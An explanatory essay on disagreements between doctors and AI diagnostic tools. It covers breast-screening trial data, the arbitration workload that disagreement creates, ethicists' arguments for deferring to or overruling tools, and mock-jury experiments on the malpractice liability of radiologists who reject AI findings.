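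The software labelled more than half of the mammograms "normal" in the radiologist's list. It also rated about 1.5% as highly suspicious, but did not show her this rating at first. If she called one of these normal, an alert appeared, showing the suspicious area and prompting her to reconsider. She could then accept or reject the suggestion. Radiologists therefore judged the suspicious cases themselves before seeing the software's rating, and saw no alert if they had already spotted the problem.

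PRAIM shows what came of disagreements in both directions:

| | Software suspicious, radiologist had said normal | Software normal, case still went to conference |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 2,233 | 8,032 |
| Women recalled | 541 | 1,905 |
| Cancers found | 204 | 20 |
| Recalls that found cancer | 38% | 1% |

Recalls prompted by the software's alerts found cancer unusually often, compared with 14.5% of recalls in the AI group as a whole. When radiologists recalled women whom the software had labelled normal, they were nearly always mistaken, but 20 of these women had cancers that would have been missed if the label had been final. Eisemann and colleagues state that the 204 cancers in the first column would have gone undetected without the alerts. That may be slightly too strong, because another radiologist also read each mammogram and might have caught some of them.

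Radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts and rejected the other 1,156. Nobody yet knows how many of the rejected alerts were correct. If cancer were as common among the rejected alerts as among the accepted ones, radiologists would have dismissed about 220 cancers. The true number is probably lower, since they presumably accepted the most convincing alerts. Follow-up over two to three years should give a better estimate. A rejected alert may also leave a record that a jury could see if the woman is later found to have cancer.

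Overall, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the group with software and 5.7 in the group without it, and they recalled slightly fewer women in the software group. More than half the increase came from very early cancers that had not spread beyond the milk ducts, some of which might never have caused harm. The comparison was not randomised, because radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the software. Some read the "normal" mammograms with it, then switched to their usual program for the harder cases. The researchers corrected for this statistically, and the result held up in several checks, but the evidence is weaker than MASAI's.

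### How many minutes disagreement costs

PRAIM kept both human readers. A programme that replaces one of them with software saves the time of a second reading but loses some of it to extra arbitration, because software and humans tend to disagree more often than two humans do.

Suppose that replacing a second reading saves *t* minutes per case, and each extra arbitration costs *a* minutes of staff time. Then, for *N* cases:

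minutes saved = N × (t − a × rise in the disagreement rate)

With 100,000 cases and one minute per reading, the programme saves 100,000 minutes of reading. If disagreement rises from 4% to 12%, there are 8,000 more cases to arbitrate. At five minutes each, they take 40,000 minutes, which reduces the saving to 60,000. The saving disappears when the rise in disagreement reaches *t*/*a*, the time per reading divided by the time per arbitration, which is 20 percentage points in this example.

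The result depends heavily on the two times:

| Minutes per reading | Minutes per arbitration | Saved if disagreement rises from 4% to 12% | Rise that cancels the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 60,000 | 20 points |
| 1 | 10 | 20,000 | 10 points |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10,000 | 10 points |
| 0.5 | 10 | −30,000 | 5 points |

One minute is a reasonable estimate for a reading. In PRAIM, radiologists using the software took about 50 seconds on average. The staff time for arbitration varies more because it depends on how many people take part. A three-minute discussion among the three members of a German consensus conference would use nine minutes of staff time.

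Warren and colleagues measured disagreement rates by taking the records of 45,602 women from the two London centres and replacing the second reader's decision with that of Google's software. Then 22 readers, working in pairs, arbitrated the cases that each centre's rules called for. One centre arbitrated only disagreements, and the other arbitrated every proposed recall.

| | Arbitrates disagreements | Arbitrates every proposed recall |
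|---|---|---|
| Arbitration rate, two humans | 3.9% | 11.3% |
| Arbitration rate, human and software | 9.4% | 13.8% |
| Readings saved | 23,019 | 22,583 |
| Extra arbitrations | 1,267 | 567 |
| Net saving, if an arbitration takes as long as five readings | 16,684 readings | 19,748 readings |

Warren and colleagues give these net savings as 36% and 44% of reading time. These figures are too high because they are shares of ordinary reading time alone, which leaves out the arbitration the centres were already doing. As a share of total reading and arbitration time, the savings are 33% and 34%. The software also could not process the mammograms of nearly 9% of women, for example because of breast implants, and these still need two human readers. Kelly and colleagues allowed for both in a simulation covering about 125,000 women at five services, and estimated a saving of 32%.

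At these two centres, the extra arbitration caused by disagreement took far less time than the software saved. An arbitration would have had to take as long as 18 readings at the first centre, or 40 at the second, to cancel the saving. The second centre was already sending so many cases to arbitration that the software added relatively few.

But arbitration can be harder to staff than reading. Kelly and colleagues note that some services let radiographers read mammograms but not arbitrate. At such a service, software could save radiographers time while adding to the work of radiologists, who may be in shortest supply.

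Disagreement can also be more frequent in practice than in tests on past cases. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* warns that simulations based on past cases may underestimate the burden of arbitration. Kelly and colleagues saw this problem when they ran the Google software on new mammograms at two of the services, without letting it affect care. They had set its threshold using images from around 2016. On images from late 2023, it flagged 11.3% of women for recall at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. After two weeks the team raised the threshold, and the software's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. In a live programme, arbiters would have had to handle the extra cases during those two weeks.

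### Correct findings that the arbiters rejected

When the human reader and the software disagree, a programme can lose cancer detections as well as time. If the software finds a cancer that the reader missed, the woman benefits only if the arbiters accept the finding.

In their simulation, Kelly and colleagues found that replacing the second reader with software would raise cancer detection by 18% to 20%, but no human had arbitrated the new disagreements. When Warren and colleagues had human readers arbitrate them, detection was 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 7.6 with two human readers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

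Most of the lost benefit concerned early detection. Warren and colleagues had records for at least three years after each mammogram, so they knew which women had developed cancer before their next screening or had it found then. There were 371 such women. The percentages in the study imply that the two arrangements flagged this many of them:

| | Two human readers | Human and software |
|---|---|---|
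| Before arbitration | 51 | 124 |
| After arbitration | 21 | 31 |

The software's lead shrank from 73 women to ten. Part of that lead was never real, because the software had often marked the wrong place. The arbiters overruled it on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. Of the 84 whose cancer location the researchers could check, the software had marked the cancer correctly in 44, although in 20 of these it had also marked other areas. In another four, it had found one of the woman's cancers but missed another. In the remaining 36, it had missed the cancer and flagged something else.

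The arbiters also overruled the software on 2,307 women who did not have cancer, so they were right 96% of the time when they rejected its findings. Of the 8,732 arbitrations in the study, 8,148 concerned women without cancer. Like the breast radiologists in the American hospital, a reader who has seen repeated false alarms has good reason to doubt the next one.

The readers also looked at earlier mammograms, which the software did not analyse. Three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms, compared with half of all the cases that went to arbitration with the software. A spot that has not changed in three years usually looks harmless. In a survey after the study, 12 of 21 readers said the software was unreliable when earlier images were available, and most said they only "somewhat trusted" it. Like the tools that Lebovitz and colleagues studied, it drew boxes around suspicious areas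 without showing a reason or a confidence level.

It is hard to say how many of these women would have benefited if an arbiter had recalled them, because the follow-up tests might have found nothing so early on. The arbiters also knew that their decisions would not affect real patients, and most had little experience with the software. They might have learned when to trust it if they had been told which of its findings turned out to be cancer.

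A programme could reduce disagreements by raising the software's threshold. The arbiters would then see fewer false alarms and might take the remaining findings more seriously. But the software would also stop flagging some of the faint, early cancers that human readers tend to miss, and catching those is the main reason to use it.

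## Who should give way when doctor and tool disagree

Screening programmes send disagreements to arbitration, but in most of medicine a doctor who disagrees with a tool has to decide herself whether to change her diagnosis. Some ethicists think she should defer to the tool if it is more accurate. Others stress her right to overrule it, or want her to call in a second doctor. These ethicists disagree partly over how good the tools are and partly over responsibility, because a tool cannot answer to the patient for a wrong diagnosis.

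### Mistakes, malfunctions and disagreements

Kempt and colleagues start by asking why the doctor and the tool differ. They call any such difference a conflict and reserve "disagreement" for conflicts that an error on one side does not explain. To illustrate, they imagine a doctor in a breast-cancer clinic who uses a tool for second opinions on three patients.

With the first patient, the doctor copies down the wrong information about earlier cancer treatment and plans treatment as if for a new case. The tool's output correctly refers to the earlier treatment, so the doctor should correct the mistake. With the second patient, the tool reports cancer at a very late stage, but the patient feels well, and the staff soon discover that the tool misread the images. This is a malfunction, so the doctor should ignore the output.

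With the third patient, the doctor finds no cancer and the tool reports early-stage cancer. She can see how the tool might have reached that result, and she isn't sure enough of her own diagnosis to dismiss it. Only this conflict is a disagreement as Kempt and colleagues define it.

These categories are easier to apply afterwards than at the time. Either the doctor or the tool is wrong about whether the third patient has cancer, even if the doctor was careful and the tool was working normally. If the tool had reported an early cancer instead of a late one for the second patient, the doctor might have mistaken the malfunction for a disagreement. Still, the distinction is a reason to recheck the patient's file and images before debating who has the better judgment.

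### Playing safe and letting the machine go first

Kempt and colleagues warn that a tool meant to improve diagnosis could make it worse if doctors become reluctant to suggest risky diagnoses, such as rare diseases, because the tool can contradict them. They are particularly worried by a proposal that a tool should offer its diagnosis only when its confidence is well above the individual doctor's success rate for that disease, because each suggestion would then imply that the doctor was probably wrong.

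A success rate can also reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose one of 200 patients has a rare disease. A doctor who diagnoses it in three of them, including the one who has it, is right about 198 patients. A colleague who never considers the disease is right about 199, but misses the only patient who needed the diagnosis. Nobody seems to have measured whether tools make doctors more cautious about diagnosing rare diseases, so this harm is a prediction.

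The other harm is that doctors wait for the tool's output and confirm it, instead of forming their own diagnosis and comparing the two, so no disagreement can arise. The evidence for this harm is better, since experiments have shown that a tool's marks can lead inexperienced readers to abandon a correct reading.

In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, Kempt and Nagel (2021) suggest that designers could prevent this with a tool that responds only to a diagnosis the doctor has already made. They also appeal to doctors' professional ethics. The technical solution seems more dependable, though a doctor in a hurry could still enter a token diagnosis to see the tool's answer.

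### The last word and the duty to give reasons

Kempt and colleagues call a disagreement "meaningful" only if the doctor can understand how the tool produced its diagnosis, at least well enough to see the diagnosis as an assessment of evidence. People who differ over a matter of taste cannot resolve it by argument, because neither has reasons that the other could test. A doctor is in much the same position if the tool's only output is the word "cancer". A mark on the image gives her something to examine, but it may not be enough. The American radiologist, for example, could not tell why software had marked some specks of calcium and not others.

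They relax this requirement for methods such as radiomics, in which software extracts information that doctors cannot see in the images themselves. They argue that a doctor who chooses such a method should expect surprising results, so a surprising result can still be part of a meaningful disagreement. But choosing the method does not help her judge whether a particular result is right.

Kempt and colleagues argue that the doctor should make the final decision, because only she can take responsibility for it. They call this her "prerogative to be wrong". But if the tool's diagnosis is reasonable, she has a duty to have reasons for rejecting it, just as she would with a colleague's.

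This gives the doctor back some of the burden of proof that they wanted to spare her. They reply that the burden is ethical: she has to justify the decision because she is responsible for the patient, not because the tool knows better. That may be little comfort to a doctor who has to write an explanation whenever she overrides the tool but never when she accepts its output.

They also suggest that a doctor who makes a mistake deserves less blame if she consulted a tool first, and may deserve even less if the tool agreed with her. If patients and courts assign blame the same way, she has a reason to follow the tool even when she thinks it is wrong. Researchers have used mock jurors to test whether people assign blame this way.

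### The rule of disagreement

In *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, Kempt and Nagel (2021) proposed a rule of disagreement under which the doctor first makes her own diagnosis. She can proceed if an autonomous diagnostic system confirms it, but must ask another physician for a second opinion if the system contradicts it.

The argument for the rule begins with two doctors, whom Kempt and Nagel treat as peers whose opinions deserve equal weight. If they agree, the doctor in charge has no reason to think she is mistaken. If they disagree, she must justify her final diagnosis, which she can do by discussing the evidence with her colleague until one persuades the other or they decide to order more tests.

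A doctor who disagrees with a diagnostic tool cannot discuss the case with it, because it neither gives reasons nor responds to hers. She could adjust its settings until the output looked sensible, but the output would then only confirm what she already believed. Some methods estimate which features of a case most influenced the output. Kempt and Nagel accept that these methods are useful, but think the doctor has to read her own assumptions into the results, so they are not an independent explanation. She can therefore neither verify nor refute the tool's diagnosis. A second doctor can discuss the case with her and share responsibility for the result.

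Kempt and Nagel offer an analogy in which a doctor asks a colleague with an excellent record for a second opinion. The colleague reaches a different diagnosis but dies before they can discuss it. Kempt and Nagel hold that the doctor may not simply adopt this diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer take responsibility for it. This isn't very convincing, since the doctor could adopt it and take responsibility herself. If her colleague was usually right when they differed, ignoring the diagnosis might be reckless.

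The rule also needs a definition of "contradicts". Kempt and Nagel write at one point that the second doctor is needed when the tool's result deviates "too far" from the first diagnosis, but they don't give a limit. The missing limit hardly matters for a yes-or-no question, but a difference of several months in a child's estimated bone age may change nothing. The hospital would have to choose a limit for such cases, which would determine how often the rule applied.

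When Kempt and Nagel apply the rule to patients who ask for a second opinion, they concede that a conflict cancels the benefit expected from the tool, because a second physician has to step in after all. The conflict cancels the saving in labour, but it may still have caught an error. In a clinic where every patient would otherwise see two doctors, the rule still saves time whenever the tool agrees with the first doctor. But most patients get only one doctor's opinion, and for them the rule adds work, much as arbitration does in screening.

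They also accept that keeping a doctor in charge gives up some of the tool's speed and does little for places short of doctors. Where there are no doctors, they would let lay people use a suitable tool, because they think the need for a diagnosis outweighs their worries about responsibility.

### Do doctors exchange reasons, and does agreement need them too?

The bioethicist Benjamin Lang questioned the comparison with human colleagues in a 2022 reply, *Are physicians requesting a second opinion really engaging in a reason-giving dialectic?* A doctor who sends a scan to a specialist and gets back a one-line answer may accept it because of who wrote it. In that case the rule holds tools to a standard that colleagues do not always meet. Kempt and Nagel could answer that the doctor can at least phone the specialist and ask for reasons, but this helps only if she makes the call.

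Not all clinicians regard a tool as a peer. In *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, an interview study about detecting skin cancer, some compared AI to a more expert colleague, and others to an equal or less expert one. A rule that gives the doctor's and the tool's judgments equal weight will suit some of these clinicians better than others.

Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, raise a different objection to the rule, arguing that agreement needs justifying as much as disagreement does. Two doctors can reach the same diagnosis for different reasons, or by coincidence, and they find out only by discussing it. A doctor cannot have that discussion with a tool, so when its diagnosis matches hers, she has to explain why she counts the output as confirmation. Jongsma and Sand conclude that, by Kempt and Nagel's logic, she should consult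 another doctor in every case. Diagnosis would then take longer than it did without the tool.

Some numbers help to judge this objection. Suppose a tool is right 90% of the time and a doctor 80%, on a yes-or-no question such as whether a scan shows a clot. If their errors are independent, meaning that the doctor is no more likely to be wrong when the tool is, 1,000 patients divide like this:

| | Tool right | Tool wrong |
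|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 720 | 80 |
| Doctor wrong | 180 | 20 |

The doctor and the tool agree on 740 patients and are wrong about 20 of them. A second doctor who reviewed every agreement would review 37 patients for each error. If she reviewed the 260 disagreements instead, the first doctor would have been wrong in more than two-thirds of her cases. Jongsma and Sand are right that agreement is not proof, but that does not mean every agreement needs another doctor. A hospital could justify relying on agreement by checking a sample of past cases.

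### The case for deferring

The same table gives the basic argument for deference. When the doctor and the tool disagree, the tool is right in 180 of 260 cases, or 69%. If *t* is the tool's accuracy and *d* is the doctor's, and their errors are independent, then:

probability that the tool is right when they disagree = t(1 − d) / [t(1 − d) + d(1 − t)]

A doctor who always kept her own diagnosis would diagnose 800 of 1,000 patients correctly, and one who always deferred to the tool would diagnose 900 correctly.

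In *On the ethics of algorithmic decision-making in healthcare* (2020), Grote and Berens made a cautious argument for deferring to the tool. They imagined a dermatologist and an algorithm that classify the same patch of skin differently, with similar confidence. Without knowing how the algorithm reached its result, the dermatologist can hardly tell how much weight to give it. But the algorithm's developers probably trained and tested it on the opinions of several experts, so Grote and Berens thought deferring to it seemed reasonable.

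In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision-making* (2021), Bjerring and Busch argued that if an AI system knows better, a doctor who takes her duty to the evidence seriously will match her verdict to the system's. Her practical know-how might sometimes excuse her from doing so, but she would have to show why. They did not welcome this conclusion, because they feared that a doctor who deferred to a system she could not explain would be unable to involve patients properly in decisions.

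Independence is a strong assumption. A blurred image can mislead both the doctor and the tool, and a tool trained on experts' opinions may learn the experts' mistakes, which weakens Grote and Berens's reason for deferring. The next table keeps the two accuracies at 90% and 80% and changes only the number of patients whom both get wrong:

| Both wrong, per 1,000 patients | Disagreements | Tool right when they disagree | Agreements that are wrong |
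|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 67% | 0% |
| 20 (independent errors) | 260 | 69% | 2.7% |
| 60 | 180 | 78% | 7.3% |
| 100 | 100 | 100% | 11.1% |

When the doctor and the tool make the same errors, deferring to the tool looks better, because there are fewer cases in which the tool alone is wrong. In the bottom row, the doctor is never right when the two disagree. But their agreement becomes less reassuring, and the doctor gets no warning of the errors they share. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues call this danger "false confirmation" in *AI and XAI Second Opinion*. Jongsma and Sand's objection is therefore strongest for tools that make the same mistakes as doctors.

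The rule of disagreement can do better than deferring to the tool, but only if the second doctor doesn't share too many of the first doctor's mistakes. Suppose she is also right 80% of the time, her errors are independent of the first doctor's and the tool's, and the first doctor accepts her verdict. She then settles 208 of the 260 disagreements correctly, for a total of 928 correct diagnoses per 1,000. If she repeats half of the first doctor's mistakes but is still right 80% of the time overall, the total falls to 880, and deferring to the tool would be better. Two doctors who trained in the same department and look at the same scan could easily share that many mistakes.

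### When the doctor knows something the tool does not

A doctor's average accuracy may also be a poor guide to a particular case. If she is 95% sure of this diagnosis, and her confidence is usually justified, she can use 0.95 in the formula instead of 0.80. The tool then has only a 32% chance of being right, so she should keep her diagnosis. With independent errors and a yes-or-no question, she should give way only when her confidence is below the tool's accuracy. The British cardiologists who wanted to be about 69% sure before taking no further action set a low threshold, because a doctor who is 69% sure will be wrong in four out of five disagreements with a tool that is right 90% of the time.

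The doctor may be highly confident because she has information that the tool lacks, perhaps about an old operation missing from the electronic record. Suppose she has such information about 100 of the 1,000 patients. For those patients, she is right 95% of the time and the tool 60%. For the other 900, she is right about 78% of the time and the tool about 93%, so overall she is still right 80% of the time and the tool 90%.

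| | Disagreements | Tool right | Doctor right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor has extra information | 41 | 3 | 38 |
| Doctor has no extra information | 229 | 182 | 47 |

Overall, the tool is right in 69% of these disagreements, as before, but the doctor should nearly always override it in the first row and usually defer to it in the second. Doing so would make her right about 935 patients, more than with constant deference or with the independent second doctor.

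This depends on her recognising which row applies, and people may be bad at that. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis of experiments in medicine and other fields, found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Some relied on the AI too much and others too little. A doctor who wants to override a more accurate tool should therefore be able to name a fact the tool lacked, rather than rely on a general feeling that she knows the patient better.

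Even when the tool is probably right, the doctor need not treat it as certain to be right. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) describes a radiologist who thinks a tumour may be malignant. A more accurate AI system classifies it as benign with high confidence. The radiologist has disagreed with the system before and been wrong, so he defers to it and does not recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies.

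Lang and colleagues think the radiologist was arguably obliged to defer, and that nobody is fully to blame for the death. They want the people involved to take responsibility anyway and share it. The hospital and its staff would explain the decision to the family and make amends. The developers would try to anticipate the system's errors and prevent them from recurring.

This is a humane proposal, but the radiologist could have accepted that the system was probably right and still ordered the biopsy, which would have been better. If the system were right in 69% of such disagreements, the chance of cancer would still be 31%. If missing a cancer is ten times as bad as doing an unnecessary biopsy, a biopsy is worthwhile whenever the chance of cancer is above one in 11, or about 9%. Ordering the test would therefore make sense unless the system's record in such disagreements was much better than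 in this example.

### The right to overrule

Several laws and guidelines protect the doctor's power to reject a tool's output. The European Union's AI Act requires that the people who oversee high-risk systems be able to disregard, override or reverse the systems' output. The World Health Organization and the American Medical Association make similar recommendations. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, call this the overruling approach. They grant that it makes clear who is responsible and that patients may prefer it.

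Their main complaint is that the guidelines do not specify when a doctor should use this power. She could reject a reliable tool merely because she dislikes machines, and the patient could suffer. Their example from outside medicine is the Smiler rollercoaster at the English theme park Alton Towers, where five people were seriously injured in 2015 after staff overrode a computerised safety system.

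As Pozzi and colleagues acknowledge, these guidelines do not require anyone to overrule a system in every disagreement. They give the doctor the final decision, whereas the argument for deference concerns which diagnosis is more likely to be right. The two are compatible because a doctor who makes the final decision can still accept the tool's diagnosis. Leaving the decision to her is also a sensible precaution against malfunctions, such as the report of late-stage cancer in a patient who felt well.

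### The patient with a small clot

Pozzi and colleagues consider deference, overruling and the second opinion each too simple. They make their case with an imaginary 75-year-old patient who arrives at an emergency department with sudden shortness of breath, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. A CT scan shows a small clot in one of the lung's minor arteries. Such clots can be dangerous, and the usual treatment is a drug that stops blood from clotting. But the patient has kidney disease and has bled from the gut before, so the drug could cause serious bleeding. Doctors are also unsure whether clots this small always need treatment.

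A hypothetical tool called PE-TER, which performs about as well as human clinicians, recommends a full dose of the drug. Dr Parker prefers to withhold it and watch the patient closely. She has seen that the patient is stable and has heard the patient's worries about bleeding. PE-TER has compared the patient's data with the outcomes of similar patients.

Pozzi and colleagues reject both deferring to PE-TER and overruling it, because either would waste useful knowledge, whether what Dr Parker has learned at the bedside or what the tool has drawn from other patients. They also reject a second opinion, because treatment may be urgent and another doctor might recommend something different again. They suggest that Dr Parker could instead adjust her plan in light of the tool's output, for example by giving a short course of the drug.

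More generally, Pozzi and colleagues advise asking what the disagreement is about. The doctor and the tool may have used different evidence, given the same evidence different weight, or accepted different risks. Here both recommendations are cautious, but PE-TER's guards against the clot and Dr Parker's against bleeding. A doctor could respond by adjusting a dose, repeating a test, looking for new evidence or referring the patient to another specialist. They conclude that no standard protocol can handle every kind of disagreement.

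Their case is a good argument against applying one rule to all treatment decisions, where the patient's wishes matter, but a weaker one against a rule for diagnosis. Dr Parker and PE-TER agree that there is a clot, so Kempt and Nagel's rule, as written, would not apply. The objection about urgency is odd, because Dr Parker's own plan is to wait and watch, which should leave time to phone a colleague.

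The short course is not obviously the best answer either, because it might carry some risk of bleeding and still undertreat the clot. Pozzi and colleagues suppose at one point that PE-TER compared this patient with people who were otherwise healthy. If it did, Dr Parker has a specific reason to reject its recommendation and does not need to choose the short course as a compromise.

Pozzi and Jongsma's *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine* describes a 68-year-old patient whose symptoms could mean either a severe heart condition or a less urgent digestive problem. There is no diagnosis halfway between the two. If the doctor suspects a digestive problem and a tool's output points to the heart, the sensible response is to test the heart promptly, even if she thinks the tool is probably wrong.

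A hospital also needs a default for busy nights, because a doctor who must weigh evidence, risks and values afresh in every disagreement is left with the uncertainty that Kempt and colleagues wanted to spare her. The rule of disagreement could be that default, except in emergencies or when a quick test would settle the matter.

### How accurate the tools are

Pozzi and colleagues also doubt the premise behind deferring to AI, which is that it outperforms doctors. They think that researchers who report this often exaggerate, and that such reports do not reflect what AI can do in practice. That doubt is now hard to sustain for some kinds of diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes a study, published in *Science* that month, that compared the company's system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions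 and ordering tests.

| Simulated cases | MAI-DxO correct | Physicians correct |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The emergency cases are the more useful comparison for ordinary practice, because the *New England Journal* cases were unusually hard. The physicians had reference materials for the journal cases. If errors on the journal cases were independent, only the system would be right in about 42 cases out of 100, and only the physician in about nine. Even if the two were never wrong about the same case, only the system would be right in 53 and only the physician in 20. On cases like these, a generalist who disagreed with the system should usually give way.

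But the simulation leaves out some of what Dr Parker relied on. A doctor in a simulated case cannot notice that the patient looks better than the test results suggest. The study therefore cannot show how often a doctor at the bedside has information that would justify an override. It also compared the system with generalists, and specialists working in their own field might do much better.

MAI-DxO's results also do not carry over to other tools, so they give a doctor no reason to defer to the clot detector. When that detector disagreed with radiologists, it was usually right at one hospital and usually wrong at another.

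## How jurors and patients judge a doctor who overrules a tool

A doctor who overrides a tool and is wrong may have to defend that decision in court, even if the odds favoured it at the time. Kempt and colleagues thought she would deserve less blame for a mistake if she had consulted a tool first. Experiments with mock jurors, who judge whether the doctor in an invented case was at fault, suggest that she gets more blame if the tool was right.

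### The standard of care

To win a malpractice suit, a patient generally has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of care and that this caused the harm. The standard is what a reasonably careful doctor in the same specialty would have done in the same circumstances. A doctor can meet it and still make an error. For example, a radiologist who misses a faint bleed is not negligent if many careful radiologists would have missed it too.

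Jurors who already know what happened to the patient find it hard to keep that distinction in mind. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that jurors can see an abnormality for themselves once somebody points it out. They then find it hard to excuse a trained specialist who missed it. This is a form of hindsight bias.

A recorded AI finding makes her defence harder still. According to *Radiologist burnout*, a 2026 paper, some institutions permanently store the software's findings with the images. Without software, the patient's lawyer depends on expert witnesses who already know there was a bleed when they look at the scan, but a stored finding lets the lawyer show jurors a mark made before anyone knew the outcome. The radiologist then has to explain why she dismissed a warning as well as why she missed the bleed, which adds a legal burden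 to the moral one that Kempt and colleagues described.

The software's flag is weaker evidence against the radiologist than it looks. Software may respond to a pattern that few radiologists could see, so a correct flag does not prove that a careful radiologist would have found the bleed. Jurors also hear only about correct flags, because a patient whose doctor rightly dismissed a false alarm has no reason to sue. In the London breast-screening study, arbiters overruled the software on 2,400 women, of whom 2,307 did not have cancer. Only the other 93 could have sued over a missed cancer, and their juries might not have heard about the 2,307.

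### A missed bleed and a missed cancer

Bernstein and colleagues measured how much such a flag matters in a randomised experiment that *NEJM AI* published in 2025. The radiology news site AuntMinnie gives the results in *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* One group of 652 people read about a radiologist who was being sued for missing a brain bleed, and another group of 682 read about a missed lung cancer. Each person saw one of five versions of the case, then said whether the radiologist had met her duty of care. The table shows the share who said she had not, and so sided with the patient:

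| Version of the case | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the radiologist rejected a correct flag from the AI, the share of jurors who sided against her was 17 percentage points higher for the bleed and 14 points higher for the cancer than when she used no AI. When the AI made the same mistake she did, jurors judged her about as harshly as when she used no AI, and the small differences could easily be due to chance. The AI's agreement gave her no clear protection unless jurors also learned that its negative results were rarely wrong.

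In the bleed case, the share of jurors who sided against the radiologist was 24 percentage points lower when they were told that half of the AI's flags were false alarms, and was no longer clearly different from the share when there was no AI. In the cancer case, the share was only about six points lower when jurors were told the error rates, which could be chance with roughly 136 people reading each version. The evidence that disclosing error rates protects a radiologist therefore comes mainly from the bleed case.

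Bernstein and colleagues suggest that reminding jurors the AI was imperfect made them more forgiving of the radiologist. This seems more likely than jurors having worked out what the error rate implied. If half of a tool's flags are correct, a flagged scan has an even chance of showing a bleed, which gives the radiologist a strong reason to look very carefully. With many real tools, far more than half of the flags are false alarms, so their error rates might help the defence more.

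None of the five versions had a human colleague who spotted the abnormality, so the experiment cannot show whether jurors punish a doctor for overruling AI in particular or for dismissing any correct second opinion. Most experiments on automation bias lack the same comparison.

An earlier study of treatment decisions, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), asked 2,000 American adults to judge a physician who accepted or rejected an AI system's advice and whose decision then harmed the patient. Tobia and colleagues found potential jurors "surprisingly favorable" to the use of AI (quoted in Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability*), whereas legal scholars had argued that following unusual AI advice would expose physicians to lawsuits.

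### One reading or two

In a follow-up, Bernstein and colleagues tested whether a radiologist's workflow affects how jurors judge her. The study appeared in *Nature Health* in March 2026, and its preprint is titled *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*. The 282 participants read about a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flagged the CT scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug, which is dangerous for someone with a brain bleed, and suffered permanent brain damage.

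In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, and 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient. In the other, she read it without the AI, then again with the result, and 74 of 140 (53%) sided with the patient. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0002). In the earlier experiment, a similar share (56%) sided against a radiologist who had no AI, so the extra reading may have cancelled most of the penalty for overruling the tool.

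This result is slightly odd, because missing the same bleed twice is hardly better than missing it once. Jurors seem to have given the radiologist credit for care when she read the scan twice. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* raises the possibility that a single reading looks like passive deference to the machine. That doesn't quite fit, because the radiologist who read the scan once had just rejected the machine's finding. Perhaps jurors thought she had dismissed it too quickly, but the study did not record their reasons.

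The study also changed two things at once, because the second radiologist looked at the scan twice and formed an opinion before seeing the AI's. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that the early opinion may explain the result. If so, a hospital could get the legal benefit by having radiologists record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, without a full second reading of every scan. AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal, points out that the study also doesn't show whether reading twice would help a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality too.

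### From a short case to a real trial

Researchers use invented cases because real ones are scarce. Most malpractice claims settle privately, and those that reach court take years, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports few established precedents on AI and malpractice in fields such as radiology. Precedents may come soon, since lawsuits have followed new imaging technologies more and more quickly. In Berlin's records from Cook County, Illinois, the gap between a new technology and the first lawsuit over it shrank from more than ten years for ultrasound to eight for CT and four for MRI.

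The researchers assigned the versions at random, so the experiments are good evidence that people judge the same mistake differently when the radiologist has rejected the tool's flag. The percentages do not predict verdicts, however, because real jurors see the scan, hear experts from both sides and receive instructions from a judge. They also have to decide whether the mistake caused the harm, whereas the mock jurors only had to say whether the radiologist met her duty of care.

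Real jurors also deliberate, which could make the effect larger. Suppose a court draws 12 jurors at random from people like those who read the bleed case. At least seven would initially side with the patient in about 56% of juries if there was no AI, and in about 92% if the AI had found the bleed. If juries usually adopt the view of their initial majority, a 17-point gap in individual judgments would become a 36-point gap in verdicts. Expert testimony about how often good radiologists miss such bleeds could make the effect smaller.

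In some countries, court-appointed experts decide these cases instead of jurors. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the American pattern extends to such countries. Experts know more than jurors about how often careful doctors miss things, but they can have hindsight bias too.

### Defensive medicine

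Most cases never reach a jury, but a radiologist who expects juries to punish a wrong override may change how she works. Grayson Baird, who worked on the mock-jury studies, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive to go along with AI because a mistaken override can be held against them. A radiologist could report the tool's finding as her own, or order a follow-up scan that she thinks is unnecessary. Doctors call it defensive medicine when they order tests or treatments mainly to avoid being sued. The extra tests cause patients anxiety and discomfort, and everyone shares the expense.

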